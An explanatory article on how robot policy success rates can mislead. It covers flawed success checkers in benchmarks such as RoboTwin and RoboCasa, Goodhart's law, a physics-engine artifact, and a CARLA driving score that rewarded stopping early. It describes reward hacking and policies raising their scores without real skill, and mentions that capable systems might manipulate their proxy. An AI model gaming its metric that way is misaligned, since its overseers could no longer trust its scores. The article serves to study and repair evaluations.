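# Robot Task Success Rates as Proxies: How a Policy Can Score Better and Work Worse

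## What a robot's success rate measures and what it leaves out

Robot manipulation is the part of robotics that deals with moving objects, such as picking them up, opening drawers or folding cloth. In current research, the program that controls the arm is usually a policy, a learned function that takes in camera images, the state of the robot's joints and usually a written instruction, and outputs motions. Researchers compare policies by success rate, the share of test attempts that count as completed. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) call it the dominant metric in the field, but complain that papers commonly report it with little or no information about the number of runs, the initial scene or the criteria for success.

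*What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes success rates as a proxy for things people want from robots in the real world, like tidying a home or folding laundry. A proxy is a quantity people measure in place of the one that matters. The steps that produce a success rate determine how good a proxy it is.

### From an instruction to a percentage

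Suppose a lab wants to know how well a one-armed robot follows the instruction "put the cup on the shelf". The lab must choose which cup to use, where it may stand, what else is on the table, where to mount the cameras and how bright the room is. These choices and the wording of the instruction are the test conditions. For each attempt, the lab draws one starting arrangement from them. The policy then receives new images and sends a new motion command perhaps 20 or 30 times a second, until the cup is on the shelf or time runs out. Each attempt is called an episode, or rollout, and a success checker marks it as a success or a failure. In a simulator, the checker is usually a few lines of code that read the exact positions of the objects. In a physical lab, it is often a person watching.

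Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, write this down compactly. A task, for them, is a pair: a distribution of starting states, μ₀, and a goal predicate g that maps any state of the simulated world to 1 or 0. For the cup the predicate would be On(cup, shelf), and the simulation stops once it holds. If v₁, …, v_N are the verdicts on N episodes, the success rate is

T = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_N) / N

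so 40 ones out of 50 give 80%. Mees, Hermann and colleagues (2021), in *CALVIN*, instead compare the first state of an episode with the last and apply thresholds to the change: a drawer has to move at least 10 cm, and a block has to rise at least 5 cm off the table.

Published success rates are usually also averaged over tasks. *RoboCasa* (Nasiriany, Maddukuri and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of 47.6% for its best policy across 24 basic kitchen tasks. Opening and closing doors and drawers turned out to be much easier to learn than picking things up and placing them elsewhere. The cup task requires picking and placing, so the average is a poor guide to how often the policy would succeed at it.

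Most policies in this field start from imitation learning, in which a person steers the robot through a task and training adjusts the policy to reproduce the person's actions. The basic form is called behavioral cloning. LIBERO comes with 50 such demonstrations per task. In reinforcement learning, the policy makes its own attempts, and training makes the behavior that earned reward more likely. Mees and colleagues point out that their checker's result can serve as the reward, in which case the same code trains and grades the policy. Fine-tuning means training an existing policy further on data or rewards for a particular task. When Nasiriany and colleagues trained a policy from scratch on 50 demonstrations of moving two vegetables to a cutting board, it succeeded 2% of the time. A policy that had already learned the basic kitchen tasks reached 12% after fine-tuning on the same 50 demonstrations.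 A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a policy that outputs robot actions and is built on a model already trained on large amounts of images and text.

Physical tests have real friction and real light, but they are slow, and no lab can reset a table exactly. Simulators repeat a starting arrangement exactly and run thousands of episodes cheaply, with approximate physics and approximate pictures. That convenience explains why the common benchmarks, published packages of tasks, conditions and checkers on which any lab can score its policy, are simulated. Five of them recur throughout the literature:

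- LIBERO has 130 tasks in four suites, and Liu and colleagues built it to study how a robot carries knowledge from one task to the next.
- CALVIN has 34 tasks at a desk with a drawer, a sliding door and colored blocks, and its long test consists of 1,000 chains of five instructions.
- SimplerEnv, which Li, Hsu and colleagues introduced in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024), imitates two common physical robot setups so that labs can test policies trained on real-world data.
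- RoboCasa has 100 kitchen tasks in 120 kitchens; its successor, *RoboCasa365* (2026), has 365 tasks in 2,500 kitchens.
- RoboTwin 2.0, the work of Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RoboTwin 2.0*, has 50 tasks for two-armed robots and varies the clutter, lighting, background, table height and wording of the instruction.

The use of them is lopsided. Jiang and colleagues counted 79 preprints that reported LIBERO results in March 2026 alone.

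### What a reader infers from the number

A reader might see a success rate of 80% and conclude that the robot is good at putting cups on shelves, and better than last year's 72%. This assumes that the criteria for success match what people mean by the task, that the test conditions represent those the robot will meet, and that the number is precise enough to rank one policy against another. Any of these assumptions can be false while the others are true.

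Kress-Gazit and colleagues report that three of them disagreed about whether a robot had succeeded at pouring ice from a cup into a sink. The robot poured the ice in, hovered above the table for a few seconds, then set the cup down and tipped it over. Two of the three called the episode a failure and the third called it a success. A coded success check would have avoided the disagreement without settling which verdict was right. Nasiriany and colleagues found jerky motions and collisions in many of RoboCasa's machine-generated demonstrations, even though the generator had discarded every attempt that failed a success check. Checkers can also make mistakes, passing unfinished work (a phantom success) or failing finished work (a silent failure).

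A robot's success rate can depend heavily on the test conditions. Kress-Gazit and colleagues ran two shirt-folding policies from the same five starting arrangements, five times each, and the policies scored 72% and 80%. Both always succeeded from three of the arrangements, so on the other two the weaker policy managed 3 folds in 10 and the stronger one 5 in 10. The weaker policy could therefore have scored 100%, 72% or 30%, depending on which arrangements were tested. After a reorganization of the lab, the team retested that policy on four of the five arrangements, where it had earlier succeeded 13 times in 20, and it succeeded 0 times in 8. The shirts lay as before, so presumably something else in the scene now differed from what the policy had seen in training.

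Researchers call conditions inside the range of the training data in-distribution and those outside it out-of-distribution. Held-out conditions are those a lab deliberately keeps out of training, tuning and model selection. In RoboCasa's own test, for example, the objects are new to the policy, and two of the five test kitchens have styles absent from training. Omitted cases are situations the robot is meant to handle but the test does not sample.

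The same instruction can describe an easy task or a hard one. *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Yang, Eppner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Retrieve the mug", which is a simple reach if the mug stands in front of the robot and a search problem if it sits in a closed cabinet somewhere in a large kitchen. Success rates can also fall sharply when a robot must follow several instructions in a row. In a single CALVIN scene, the baseline policy of Mees and colleagues completed 53.9% of single instructions but 0.08% of five-instruction chains.

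In the shirt test, 72% and 80% are 18 and 20 successful folds out of 25, a difference of two shirts. With 25 independent episodes, a success rate near 80% has a standard error of 8 points, as large as the difference between the two rates.

A flawed proxy does more harm in some uses than in others. Li and colleagues accept that a simulator will always be an imperfect stand-in for the world and ask only that it rank policies correctly. They measure ranking errors with mean maximum rank violation. To calculate it, they take the largest difference in real success rate between each policy and any other that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it, then average these differences over all policies. For example, two policies might succeed 70% and 60% of the time on a physical robot. If their simulated scores are 40% and 50%, the violation is 0.10, because the simulator reverses their order and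 their real success rates differ by ten percentage points. If the simulated scores are 45% and 30%, the violation is zero, though both scores are far too low. This error is acceptable to a researcher choosing between the two policies, but not to a family who needs the actual success rate to decide whether to let the robot handle their dishes.

### Tested and omitted cases

The relation between the score and the performance people care about fits in one line. Let T be the success rate on the tested cases, O the success rate on the omitted cases, and w the share of omitted cases among everything the robot meets in use. Its overall success rate in use is

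J = (1 − w)T + wO

This weighted average assumes that the verdicts are correct and that the tested cases occur in the same proportions in the test as in use. The shirt example shows that the second assumption may not hold.

Now let a lab improve its cup policy. On the test, T rises from 80 to 90. Away from the test, on other shelves and other cups, O falls from 60 to 45. If half of the robot's work consists of omitted cases (w = 0.5), overall success was 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 60 = 70 and is now 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 45 = 67.5. The score has gone up ten points and the robot has become slightly worse at its job. With other weights the verdict changes:

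| w | J before | J after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 76 | 81 |
| 0.4 | 72 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 70 | 67.5 |
| 0.8 | 64 | 54 |

The break-even weight is the gain on tested cases divided by the gain plus the loss, here 10 / (10 + 15) = 0.4. Below that weight, the new policy is better overall despite its losses.

Usually, w and O are unknown. Measuring w requires a record of the situations a robot meets in service, and most of these policies have never been in service. Measuring O requires testing the cases that the evaluation omitted. Jiang and colleagues note that there is no agreed set of real-world tasks to check a benchmark against. Without O, the score constrains J very little. If T = 90 and w = 0.5, J could be anywhere from 45 to 95.

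Papers that find a mismatch between score and competence can mean quite different things by it, and three findings are worth keeping apart.

A score is inflated when it overstates competence, meaning T is higher than J. Rearranging the formula gives T − J = w(T − O), so if the verdicts are sound, a policy's score is inflated whenever it does worse on the omitted cases than on the tested ones and the omitted cases sometimes come up. Inflation describes a single policy and doesn't imply that performance is getting worse. If T goes from 80 to 90 while O goes from 60 to 70, both scores are ten points too high at w = 0.5, but the new policy is better on both the tested and the omitted cases.

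A widening gap means that T − O grows from one policy to the next. If T goes from 80 to 95 and O from 60 to 65, the gap widens from 20 points to 30 and yet the robot has improved on the omitted cases too. Something like this happened on a physical robot when Nasiriany and colleagues added simulated demonstrations to real ones. Average success on object types from the real demonstrations rose from 13.6% to 24.4%, and on object types missing from them it rose from 2.6% to 9.3%. The gap grew from 11.0 to 15.1 points. Measured as a ratio it shrank, since success on the unfamiliar objects more than tripled. (The figures for unfamiliar objects varied a great deal between training runs, so neither reading deserves much weight.)

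Degradation means that O itself falls, as it did from 60 to 45 in the cup example. The robot can still be better overall, as it was at w = 0.2. Degradation can also occur while the gap narrows, as when a policy falls from 80 to 60 on the test and from 60 to 45 elsewhere. Showing degradation requires measuring the same omitted cases before and after some change. If a finished policy's score drops when the camera is moved, that shows a gap, and therefore inflation if such camera positions occur in use, but it does not show that training made the policy worse.

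### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular form of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) consider someone who has a goal G but can observe only a proxy M, and who keeps the options for which M exceeds some threshold. A Goodhart effect occurs when this selection makes the statistical relationship between M and G collapse. For robots, M is the success rate, G is performance in use, and the options are policies. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms that can cause the collapse.

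In regressional Goodhart, the proxy is the goal plus noise (M = G + noise), so selecting for a high M also selects for lucky noise. Suppose a lab tests ten versions of its cup policy on 50 episodes each and publishes the best result. If all ten have a true success rate of 80%, the published figure will typically be in the high eighties. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses the example of drafting basketball players by height alone, and rates this as the easiest kind of Goodhart problem to correct, because anyone who knows roughly how large the noise is can adjust for it.

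Extremal Goodhart arises when optimization pushes into a region where the old relationship between the score and real performance no longer holds. Among mediocre cup policies, a higher score may well go with a better grasp, which helps at any shelf. Between 95% and 99%, gains may come from fitting the height of one shelf to the centimeter. A lab that learned to trust the score when its policies were mediocre will get little warning of the change.

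In the causal variant, an intervention changes the proxy without changing the goal, or changes the link between the two. For example, a lab might start placing the cup on a taped mark instead of anywhere on the table to save time between episodes. The success rate then rises even though the policy has not changed.

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. For example, a buyer announces that it will order from whichever supplier scores highest on a published shelf test, and the suppliers record their demonstrations at a replica of that shelf to win the order. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of learned scoring models, uses the term for a policy that actively manipulates its proxy. The paper considered this unlikely in its experiments because the models were too weak, but warned that more capable systems might one day manage it.

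Gaming here means raising a score by something other than the skill it stands for, and most of these ways of doing this require no intent. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior came before the reward. If the policy happens to drop the cup onto the shelf from a height and the checker passes it, dropping becomes more likely, because the training procedure has no representation of why anyone wanted the cup on the shelf. The people in the other examples weren't trying to inflate a score either, since the researcher with the taped mark was saving time and the lab with ten versions was following normal lab practice.

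Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey mainly about language models, use "reward hacking" only for cases where optimization raises the proxy while the true objective gets worse, a narrower meaning than gaming. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows when to expect this in a simple model where M equals G plus a discrepancy. If the discrepancy is normally distributed, Goodhart's law is very weak. If the discrepancy follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that very large discrepancies are more common than very large values of G, then among the top values of M, a higher M goes with a lower G.

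A success rate cannot exceed 100%, so it cannot have a tail of that kind, and the result does not carry over directly to robots. Selecting policies also carries different risks from training them. A lab that picks the top scorer out of ten finished policies may end up with an overrated policy, or even the wrong one, but the ten policies stay the same, whereas further training on the score changes the policy itself and can lower O.

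## When the success checker disagrees with the task

A success rate is an average of the success checker's pass/fail results, so it includes every mistake the checker makes. The programmer who writes the checker has to settle questions that the instruction leaves open. For "put the cup on the shelf", these include which coordinates count as "on", how much error to allow, and whether the robot must have let go of the cup.

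*Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) breaks a checker's work into three steps. The checker measures quantities in the scene, such as the cup's height or the gripper's opening, tests conditions on those quantities, and sets when the verdict becomes final. In the benchmarks the paper examines, the verdict becomes final at the first state that meets the conditions, and the episode ends there as a success. A policy can therefore succeed by passing once through a state that the code accepts, even if it would not have left the cup safely on the shelf.

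A common way to test a checker is to run a scripted expert, a hand-written program that knows where every object is and does the task as the benchmark's designers intended. RoboTwin 2.0 drops any test scene in which its expert fails the check. An expert's pass shows only that the checker accepts one way of doing the task, not how it judges the states a learned policy reaches when it stops halfway or does the task differently. In RoboTwin's bottle-shaking task, the checker passes a robot that lifts the bottle 3 cm and never shakes it. The expert always shakes the bottle, so its runs could not have exposed this error. In another RoboTwin task, the robot must pick up two bottles, one with each arm, and the checker also requires both bottles to be at the center of the table. The expert always meets that condition, but a policy that lifts both bottles somewhere else fails.

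### Searching for defects

To find such cases systematically, Song and colleagues built SimAudit, a pipeline in which a large language model looks for states that a checker is likely to misjudge. Its four stages are read, guess, stage and review. One of their examples is a RoboTwin task in which the robot must place an object, here a computer mouse, on a stand.

In the read stage, the model receives the instruction, the checker's code with every function it calls, the evaluation loop and the scripted expert if there is one. It first writes down what must be true for the task to be done, using only the instruction, and then what the checker accepts, using only the code. Separating these steps prevents the code from influencing the model's description of the task. For the stand, the checker requires that the horizontal distance between the object and the stand be no more than 3 cm and that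 the latest command to each gripper was to open. It doesn't check the object's height or whether the object touches the stand.

The model then predicts up to four states in which the checker and a person would disagree, along with the checker's verdict on each. For this task, one predicted state was the robot holding the object above the stand without ever setting it down. To produce that state, the model wrote a short program that ran in the unmodified simulator and used the benchmark's own robot motions. The robot grasped the mouse, carried it over the stand, lifted it and received the command to open its gripper. The checker's verdict was failure before the command and success one physics step later, and the episode ended with the mouse still in the gripper, 21 cm above the stand.

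For the review, SimAudit runs the program again with cameras on the scene. A second model receives the instruction, the pictures and the verdict, but not the code, and judges whether the robot has done the task. It also rejects states that exist only because the program teleported an object into place.

Across 142 tasks in RoboTwin 2.0, RoboCasa365 and RoboDojo (a 2026 benchmark with both simulated and physical tests), the model proposed 568 states. The checker returned the predicted verdict for 183 of them. After review and the removal of duplicates, 61 distinct defects remained across 49 tasks: 40 phantom successes and 21 silent failures. The review ruled out many states. In RoboTwin, 37 of the 91 staged states were unreachable without teleporting something, and in another 19 the pictures contradicted the claim or showed a reasonable success.

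Two human annotators confirmed all 61 defects and found no real ones in a sample of 50 rejected states, so the listed defects are very probably genuine. The number of missing defects is unknown, because the model could make only four guesses per task and any defect outside those guesses went unrecorded, so 61 is best read as a lower bound.

Song and colleagues assign each defect one main cause:

| Cause | Example | RoboTwin 2.0 | RoboCasa365 | RoboDojo |
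|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing condition | "Shake bottle" passes without shaking | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Unstated requirement | Bottles must be at the table's center | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| Proxy signal | Gripper command stands in for the actual grip | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| Loose geometry | A straw across a cup's rim counts as inside it | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Transient success | A stack passes while it is toppling | 1 | 2 | 0 |

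The direction of the error depends mostly on its cause. Missing conditions, loose geometry and transient successes all caused checkers to count unfinished tasks as successes. Unstated requirements always caused them to count finished tasks as failures, and only proxy signals caused both kinds of error.

The three benchmarks therefore err in different directions. RoboCasa365 was mostly too generous, with 17 phantom successes and one silent failure. Many of its tasks share a few helper functions that test only contact and horizontal distance, so fruit lying beside an overturned colander counts as in the colander, and a mug standing upside down under the spout counts as ready for coffee. RoboDojo was mostly too strict, with three phantom successes and nine silent failures. Several of the silent failures involved objects that look the same after a half turn, such as a figure 8, which the checker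 rejects when it is upside down. RoboTwin had 20 phantom successes and 11 silent failures.

### The gripper command

The mouse passed because RoboTwin's checker uses the last value the policy commanded to decide whether a gripper is open. It counts anything above 0.8 as open and anything below 0.2 as closed. Because the fingers need time to move, they still grip the mouse on the first physics step after the command, but the commanded value already meets the condition and the episode ends.

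The same rule also marks some completed tasks as failures. In one task, the cup is on its coaster and the arm has moved away, but the checker still returns failure while the commanded gripper value is 0.7. A policy whose continuous gripper commands stop short of the extremes can complete this task every time and score zero.

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, encountered this dependence while replaying recorded episodes. When they restored the commanded gripper value along with the physics, all 12 failed bowl-stacking episodes got their original verdicts, compared with only 7 when they restored the physics alone.

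It is unclear how much harm the mouse defect does. Song and colleagues took ten RoboTwin cases in which the checker had reported success with the object still in the gripper and let the simulation run on. In all ten, the object ended up in the right place. But the checker would also pass a policy that never let go of the object, and the recorded episode would be identical to that of a policy about to let go, because it ends before the release. Stopping early can also hide a collapse. In a task with three blocks, small overhangs that were each within tolerance added up, and the stack began to fall within 60 milliseconds of passing the check.

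A physical robot has a similar weakness if its success signal comes only from its own joint and gripper readings. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) simulates this with a success flag based only on those readings. It then compares the flag with the object's true position to find failed episodes that were marked as successes.

### Repairing a checker

Song and colleagues repair checkers in the order of the three steps. They start with the measurement because the conditions depend on it. Their repaired checker counts an object as held when the gripper's links exert force on it and as released when they don't, which rules out the mouse in midair. Next they match the conditions to the instruction, adding any that are missing (the bottle has to be shaken) and deleting any the instruction doesn't mention (the center of the table). Finally, they require the conditions to hold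 for a full second before the episode counts as a success, so a toppling stack no longer passes.

Repairing a success checker can make the task harder than the instruction requires, or it can leave the original defect in place. To guard against the first problem, the team reran the scripted experts, and the repaired checkers accepted 1,233 expert episodes. The rendered states behind the 61 defects serve as a test of whether the defects remain.

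The audit that found the defects cost an average of $0.78 in language-model calls and took an average of 18 minutes per task, or about $111 and 43 hours for all 142 tasks. The repaired checkers also need some extra simulation, because an episode can no longer end at the first accepted state. The harder part is deciding what the instruction means, which requires someone's judgment.

### Rescoring real policies

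The 61 defects are states that SimAudit constructed on purpose. To see how often released policies reach them, Song and colleagues scored the same rollouts with the original and the repaired checkers. The policies kept running after the original checker had reported success, so one that released the object a moment later could still pass the repaired checker. The comparison covered all 50 RoboTwin tasks, but only the 13 RoboCasa365 tasks and 11 RoboDojo tasks with a known defect, so the changes on those two benchmarks overstate the change across all their tasks.

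Scores rose on RoboDojo and fell on RoboTwin and RoboCasa365, except for two RoboCasa365 policies whose verdicts did not change. The largest share of changed verdicts was 9.1%, for a policy called VPP on RoboDojo, which gained credit for about ten of its 110 episodes.

The change in a score can understate a checker's error because wrong passes and wrong failures offset each other. If p is the share of episodes that the checker wrongly passes and q the share it wrongly fails, the reported score is off by p − q, while p + q of the verdicts are wrong. For π0.5, a widely used VLA, p on RoboTwin was about 4.7% and q about 0.9%. Correcting the verdicts lowered its score by 3.9 points but changed 5.6% of the verdicts.

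The errors on single tasks could be very large. In "click bell", the robot has to press a bell, but the original checker accepted contact points that the simulator reports across an air gap of up to 2 cm. When the checker was changed to require the gripper to touch the bell, X-VLA, another VLA, fell from 95% to 20%. π0.5 lost all of its successes, while LingBot-VA, a policy that predicts future video along with its actions, kept all of its own. The original scores therefore barely distinguished a policy that rings the bell from one that hovers above it. On "move stapler pad", the original checker was too strict. Evo-1 scored zero because it left the stapler a few degrees off an angle not mentioned in the instruction, but it succeeded in most episodes under the repaired checker.

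Even so, the order of the policies on each benchmark stayed the same. The top two on each show how closely:

| Benchmark | Policy | Original checker (%) | Repaired checker (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin 2.0 | LingBot-VLA 2.0 | 93.9 | 90.8 |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | LingBot-VA | 93.1 | 90.0 |
| RoboCasa365 | GR00T N1.5 (all training data) | 41.2 | 38.8 |
| RoboCasa365 | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 38.2 | 34.8 |
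| RoboDojo | Rex-M1 | 35.5 | 40.0 |
| RoboDojo | VPP | 30.0 | 39.1 |

Averaging explains much of this. X-VLA lost 75 points on the bell task, but that is one task in fifty, so its average fell by only 1.5 points. The repairs also lowered all five policies' RoboTwin scores by similar amounts, between 2.7 and 3.9 points. A lab could have trusted the original RoboTwin ranking to show which policy is generally better, but would have been badly misled if it needed a robot to press buttons. The order isn't guaranteed to hold, either. On RoboDojo, Rex-M1's lead over VPP shrank from 5.5 points to 0.9, or about one episode in 110.

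Wrong verdicts can do more damage in training than in evaluation. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys roughly 150 methods for judging robot behavior and finds that the same kinds of signal are used to filter demonstrations, reward policies, choose between candidate actions and evaluate the result. If the original bell checker supplied the reward, reinforcement learning would strengthen hovering, and the same checker would then score the result as progress. Learned success checkers avoid hand-written conditions but make their own mistakes.

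### When the order does change

*Faster and Better?* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) investigates a suspicious result: on some tasks, policies scored higher after being sped up by methods that only approximate their computation, for instance by reusing intermediate results instead of recalculating them. Such approximations add no ability. The team plotted the objects' paths against the region each checker accepts, watched videos where something looked odd, and then searched for the same faults elsewhere. They found 22 bugs and four design limitations in seven benchmarks.

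In a RoboTwin task, the instruction is to put a shoe on a mat, but the checker also required the toe to point left, as in the training demonstrations. The original policy sometimes placed the shoe facing right and failed. Without that requirement, its success rate rose from 65% to 74%, while the fastest variant's rose from 68% to 69%. Another task is to pick up bottles and drop them into a bin. An accelerated policy knocked a bottle off the table, and the checker counted a success because the bottle rolled into the accepted region. Chen and colleagues added a requirement that the gripper had been above the bin during the 250 milliseconds before the bottle entered. The original policy's success rate stayed at 24%, while the accelerated policy's dropped from 28% to 22%.

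Here the order does reverse, which Song and colleagues never saw in their overall rankings. The two results are compatible because Chen and colleagues compare similar versions of one policy on one task at a time, so errors don't average out across tasks. If each rate rests on about 100 episodes, as the whole-number percentages suggest, a 3-point lead is well within sampling noise, so the reversals deserve some caution. The 9-point correction on the shoe task is better supported than the new order.

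Even when the success checker has no bugs, its tolerance can determine which policy scores higher. For a scanning task, the team varied how far out of line the object and the scanner could be for the attempt to count as a success. At 25 mm, the original policy had a success rate of 31%, compared with 36% for an accelerated one. At 50 mm, the original policy led with 58% to the accelerated policy's 50%. Nothing in the task instruction favors either tolerance.

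Some bugs unrelated to acceleration changed scores much more. LIBERO-PRO, a variant of LIBERO with altered tasks and scenes, took some of its instructions from outdated filenames. One policy received the instruction "turn on the stove" while the checker required the stove to be off. After the fix, the original policy's success rate on one group of altered tasks rose from 0.4% to 53.2%. The correction matters because a reader could easily have taken 0.4% as proof that the policy ignores instructions. Chen and colleagues point out that the fix also moved the original policy from last place to first among the four versions. That change in ranking means little, because the versions were within 0.2 points of one another before the fix and within one point after it. In a RoboCasa task, a bug inflated scores instead. The robot had to move drinkware from one counter to another, but the two counters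 could be the same one, in which case the task was complete before the robot moved. Resampling those scenes lowered π0.5's success rate from 20% to 0%.

These repairs required deciding whether the checker or the instruction was wrong. Song and colleagues always treat the instruction as the standard. Chen and colleagues did the same for the shoe task, but for a task about sorting blocks by size, they kept the checker and added the missing ordering rule to the instruction. One could defend the original shoe checker on the grounds that every demonstration showed the toe pointing left, so a policy trained on them should have learned to do the same. That defense works if the benchmark is meant to measure imitation, but not if the score is meant to show users whether the robot does what they ask, because their request includes nothing about the toe.

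### Correct verdicts on false physics

A checker can also be correct about the final state and still record a failure that the policy didn't cause. Zhou and colleagues describe an episode in which LingBot-VA placed a can in a basket and let go. Within one physics step, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 meters per second, with no part of the robot touching it, and the can flew out. The checker reported a failure because the can was no longer in the basket.

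They traced the jump to PhysX, the physics engine that RoboTwin uses to calculate how objects move and collide. To find the distance between two shapes, the engine works with triangles and discards those it considers too thin to be useful. For a triangle with corners a, b and c, version 5.3.1 does so when

|ab × ac|² ≤ 2⁻²³

with lengths in meters. The threshold doesn't scale with the objects, so even a right triangle with two sides of 1.8 cm falls below it, and the thin walls of a basket consist of pieces about that small. Once the engine discards the triangle, it can report an overlap of about 2 cm between a can and a wall that aren't touching. It then removes the imaginary overlap in a single step, which launches the can.

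On five tasks that involve placing objects in thin-walled containers, 40 of LingBot-VA's 44 failures contained such an artifact. Zhou and colleagues changed the threshold to 2⁻⁴⁶, the value in a later version of PhysX, and LingBot-VA then succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes, compared with 89 before. On 39 other tasks, the new threshold made no difference (719 successes in 780 episodes, compared with 721 before).

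The same fault also affected the scripted expert. On the can task, RoboTwin had skipped 22 scenes because its expert failed there, and 16 of those failed runs contained an artifact. The filter was meant to guarantee solvable scenes, but an engine error caused it to remove some solvable ones before any policy had run.

This repair did change a ranking. Zhou and colleagues tested five policies in simulation and on a physical two-armed robot. A VLA called HyVLA came first in RoboTwin as released but fourth on the robot. The rank correlation between simulator and robot, where 1 means the same order, rose from 0.40 to 0.97 after the repair. That is a large improvement, but it rests on five policies with 30 physical trials each. HyVLA's new place in the simulated ranking is based on 94 successes in 100 episodes. When the team ran 200 more in the repaired engine, it succeeded 196 times, which would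 put it level with LingBot-VA.

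## Scoring formulas and simulator flaws that reward bad driving and navigation

A policy's score can rise while its behavior gets worse, even if the checker classifies every event correctly. The formula that combines the checker's results may be flawed, or the simulated physics may let a robot raise its score by doing something no real robot can do. Two well-documented cases come from fields other than robot manipulation, one from simulated driving and one from indoor navigation.

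### A driving score that peaks before the destination

CARLA is an open-source driving simulator whose organizers run a public competition, the CARLA Leaderboard. A driving policy must follow a given route through a simulated town, past staged hazards such as a construction site in its lane or a pedestrian behind a parked car. Version 2.0 of the competition has 38 kinds of hazard. Its 20 public validation routes average 12.4 km, with around 100 hazards on each.

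Hardly any policy could finish such a route without a mistake, so a plain success rate would be close to zero for everyone. The leaderboard gives partial credit instead. According to CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, the driving score for a route is

driving score = R × P

where R is the percentage of the route the car completes and P is a penalty factor that starts at 1. Each collision with a pedestrian multiplies P by 0.5, each collision with another vehicle by 0.6, and each red light the car runs by 0.7. A car that finishes the route but hits two vehicles on the way scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36.

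On a long route, this formula can make it better to stop than to drive on. Suppose a car's infractions multiply P by I on every kilometer of a route of L kilometers. After a fraction x of the route, its score as a share of the maximum is

S(x) = x · I^(Lx)

Take L = 10 and I = 0.8. Every kilometer costs the car 20% of the score it has built up, but each one adds relatively less to the distance covered. The second kilometer doubles the distance, so the score changes by a factor of 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. The tenth adds only a ninth, and the factor is 10/9 × 0.8 = 0.89. To find the peak, set the derivative to zero:

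I^(Lx) · (1 + xL ln I) = 0, so x = −1 / (L ln I)

Here that gives x ≈ 0.45. A car that parks after 4.5 km scores about 0.165, while one that drives the same way to the destination scores about 0.107.

P still falls exponentially with distance, on average, if infractions occur at random instead of at even intervals. If they average λ per kilometer and each multiplies P by p, the expected value of P after d kilometers is e^(−λ(1−p)d).

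The best stopping distance in kilometers, xL = −1/ln I, depends only on how badly the car drives. Stopping early gives a higher score when this distance is shorter than the route length L, or equivalently when I is below e^(−1/L). *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues, 2024) puts L at 10.295 km and gets a threshold of 0.907. A car whose only fault was hitting other vehicles would have to drive more than about 5 km between collisions for finishing the route to be the better choice. The incentive to stop early practically vanishes on the 150 m routes that another CARLA benchmark uses.

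### Parking after a kilometer

Zimmerlin and colleagues had entered the 2024 competition with TransFuser++ (TF++), a policy that learned to drive from camera and laser-scanner data by imitating a rule-based expert. They estimated I = 0.43 for it on the validation routes, which puts the optimum at x = 0.115, or 1.18 km. Since both inputs were estimates, they set the car's target speed to zero after 1.5 km. The leaderboard ends a route once a car has done nothing for 180 simulated seconds, and CARLA lists no penalty for that. A car that stops this early also avoids the penalty for driving too slowly, which applies only each time the car completes a quarter of the route.

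The validation routes lie in a simulated town called Town 13. The team tested one version of TF++ with training data from this town and one without:

| TF++ version | Behavior | Route completed (%) | Penalty factor P | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all towns | Drives on | 68.5 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Trained on all towns | Stops early | 11.5 | 0.43 | 5.10 |
| Town 13 withheld | Drives on | 50.2 | 0.10 | 1.08 |
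| Town 13 withheld | Stops early | 10.9 | 0.34 | 3.73 |

The driving score averages R × P over routes, so it differs from the product of the two averages. In the first pair, the car scores five times as much when it covers a sixth of the distance, even though its driving skill is the same in both rows. Scores for identical entries could differ by more than one point on the competition's server, but noise is unlikely to explain a gain of four points.

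The expert that TF++ imitates has no such reason to stop. It completed 92% of the distance with P at 0.44, or roughly 0.93 per kilometer, which is above the threshold. The formula is therefore misleading only for drivers that make frequent mistakes. The entrants in the 2024 competition were drivers of this kind. The best score that Zimmerlin and colleagues list is 6.9 out of 100, from an entry that completed 18.1% of the distance.

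They infer from such low completion figures that all good entries were stopping early, explicitly or implicitly. Low completion alone is weak evidence, since a car can also get stuck. UniAD, an earlier driving model, covered 1.4% of the validation routes without any stopping rule. But CARLA's organizers confirmed the practice in their announcement of version 2.1, where they wrote that participants were looking for "the best possible moment to stop" instead of trying to complete the route.

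### Two new formulas

Zimmerlin and colleagues propose a normalized driving score, which multiplies R by the penalty per kilometer, I, instead of the penalty accumulated over the whole drive. For a car with a steady infraction rate, the score is then 100 · x · I, which rises linearly until the destination. They also made the individual penalties harsher to keep normalized scores in a similar range to the old ones. The version of TF++ trained on all towns scores 4.94 if it keeps driving. If it stops early, multiplying its completion by its per-kilometer penalty gives only about 2.

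The organizers chose a different formula, which took effect in March 2025. In CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the penalty factor is

P = 1 / (1 + Σ cⱼnⱼ)

where nⱼ is the number of infractions of type j and cⱼ its weight: 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for a vehicle, 0.4 for a red light. CARLA describes this as a switch from an exponential penalty to a linear one, though only the denominator is linear. If a car's infractions would add k to the denominator over a full route, its score after a fraction x is x / (1 + kx). The slope, 1 / (1 + kx)², is always positive.

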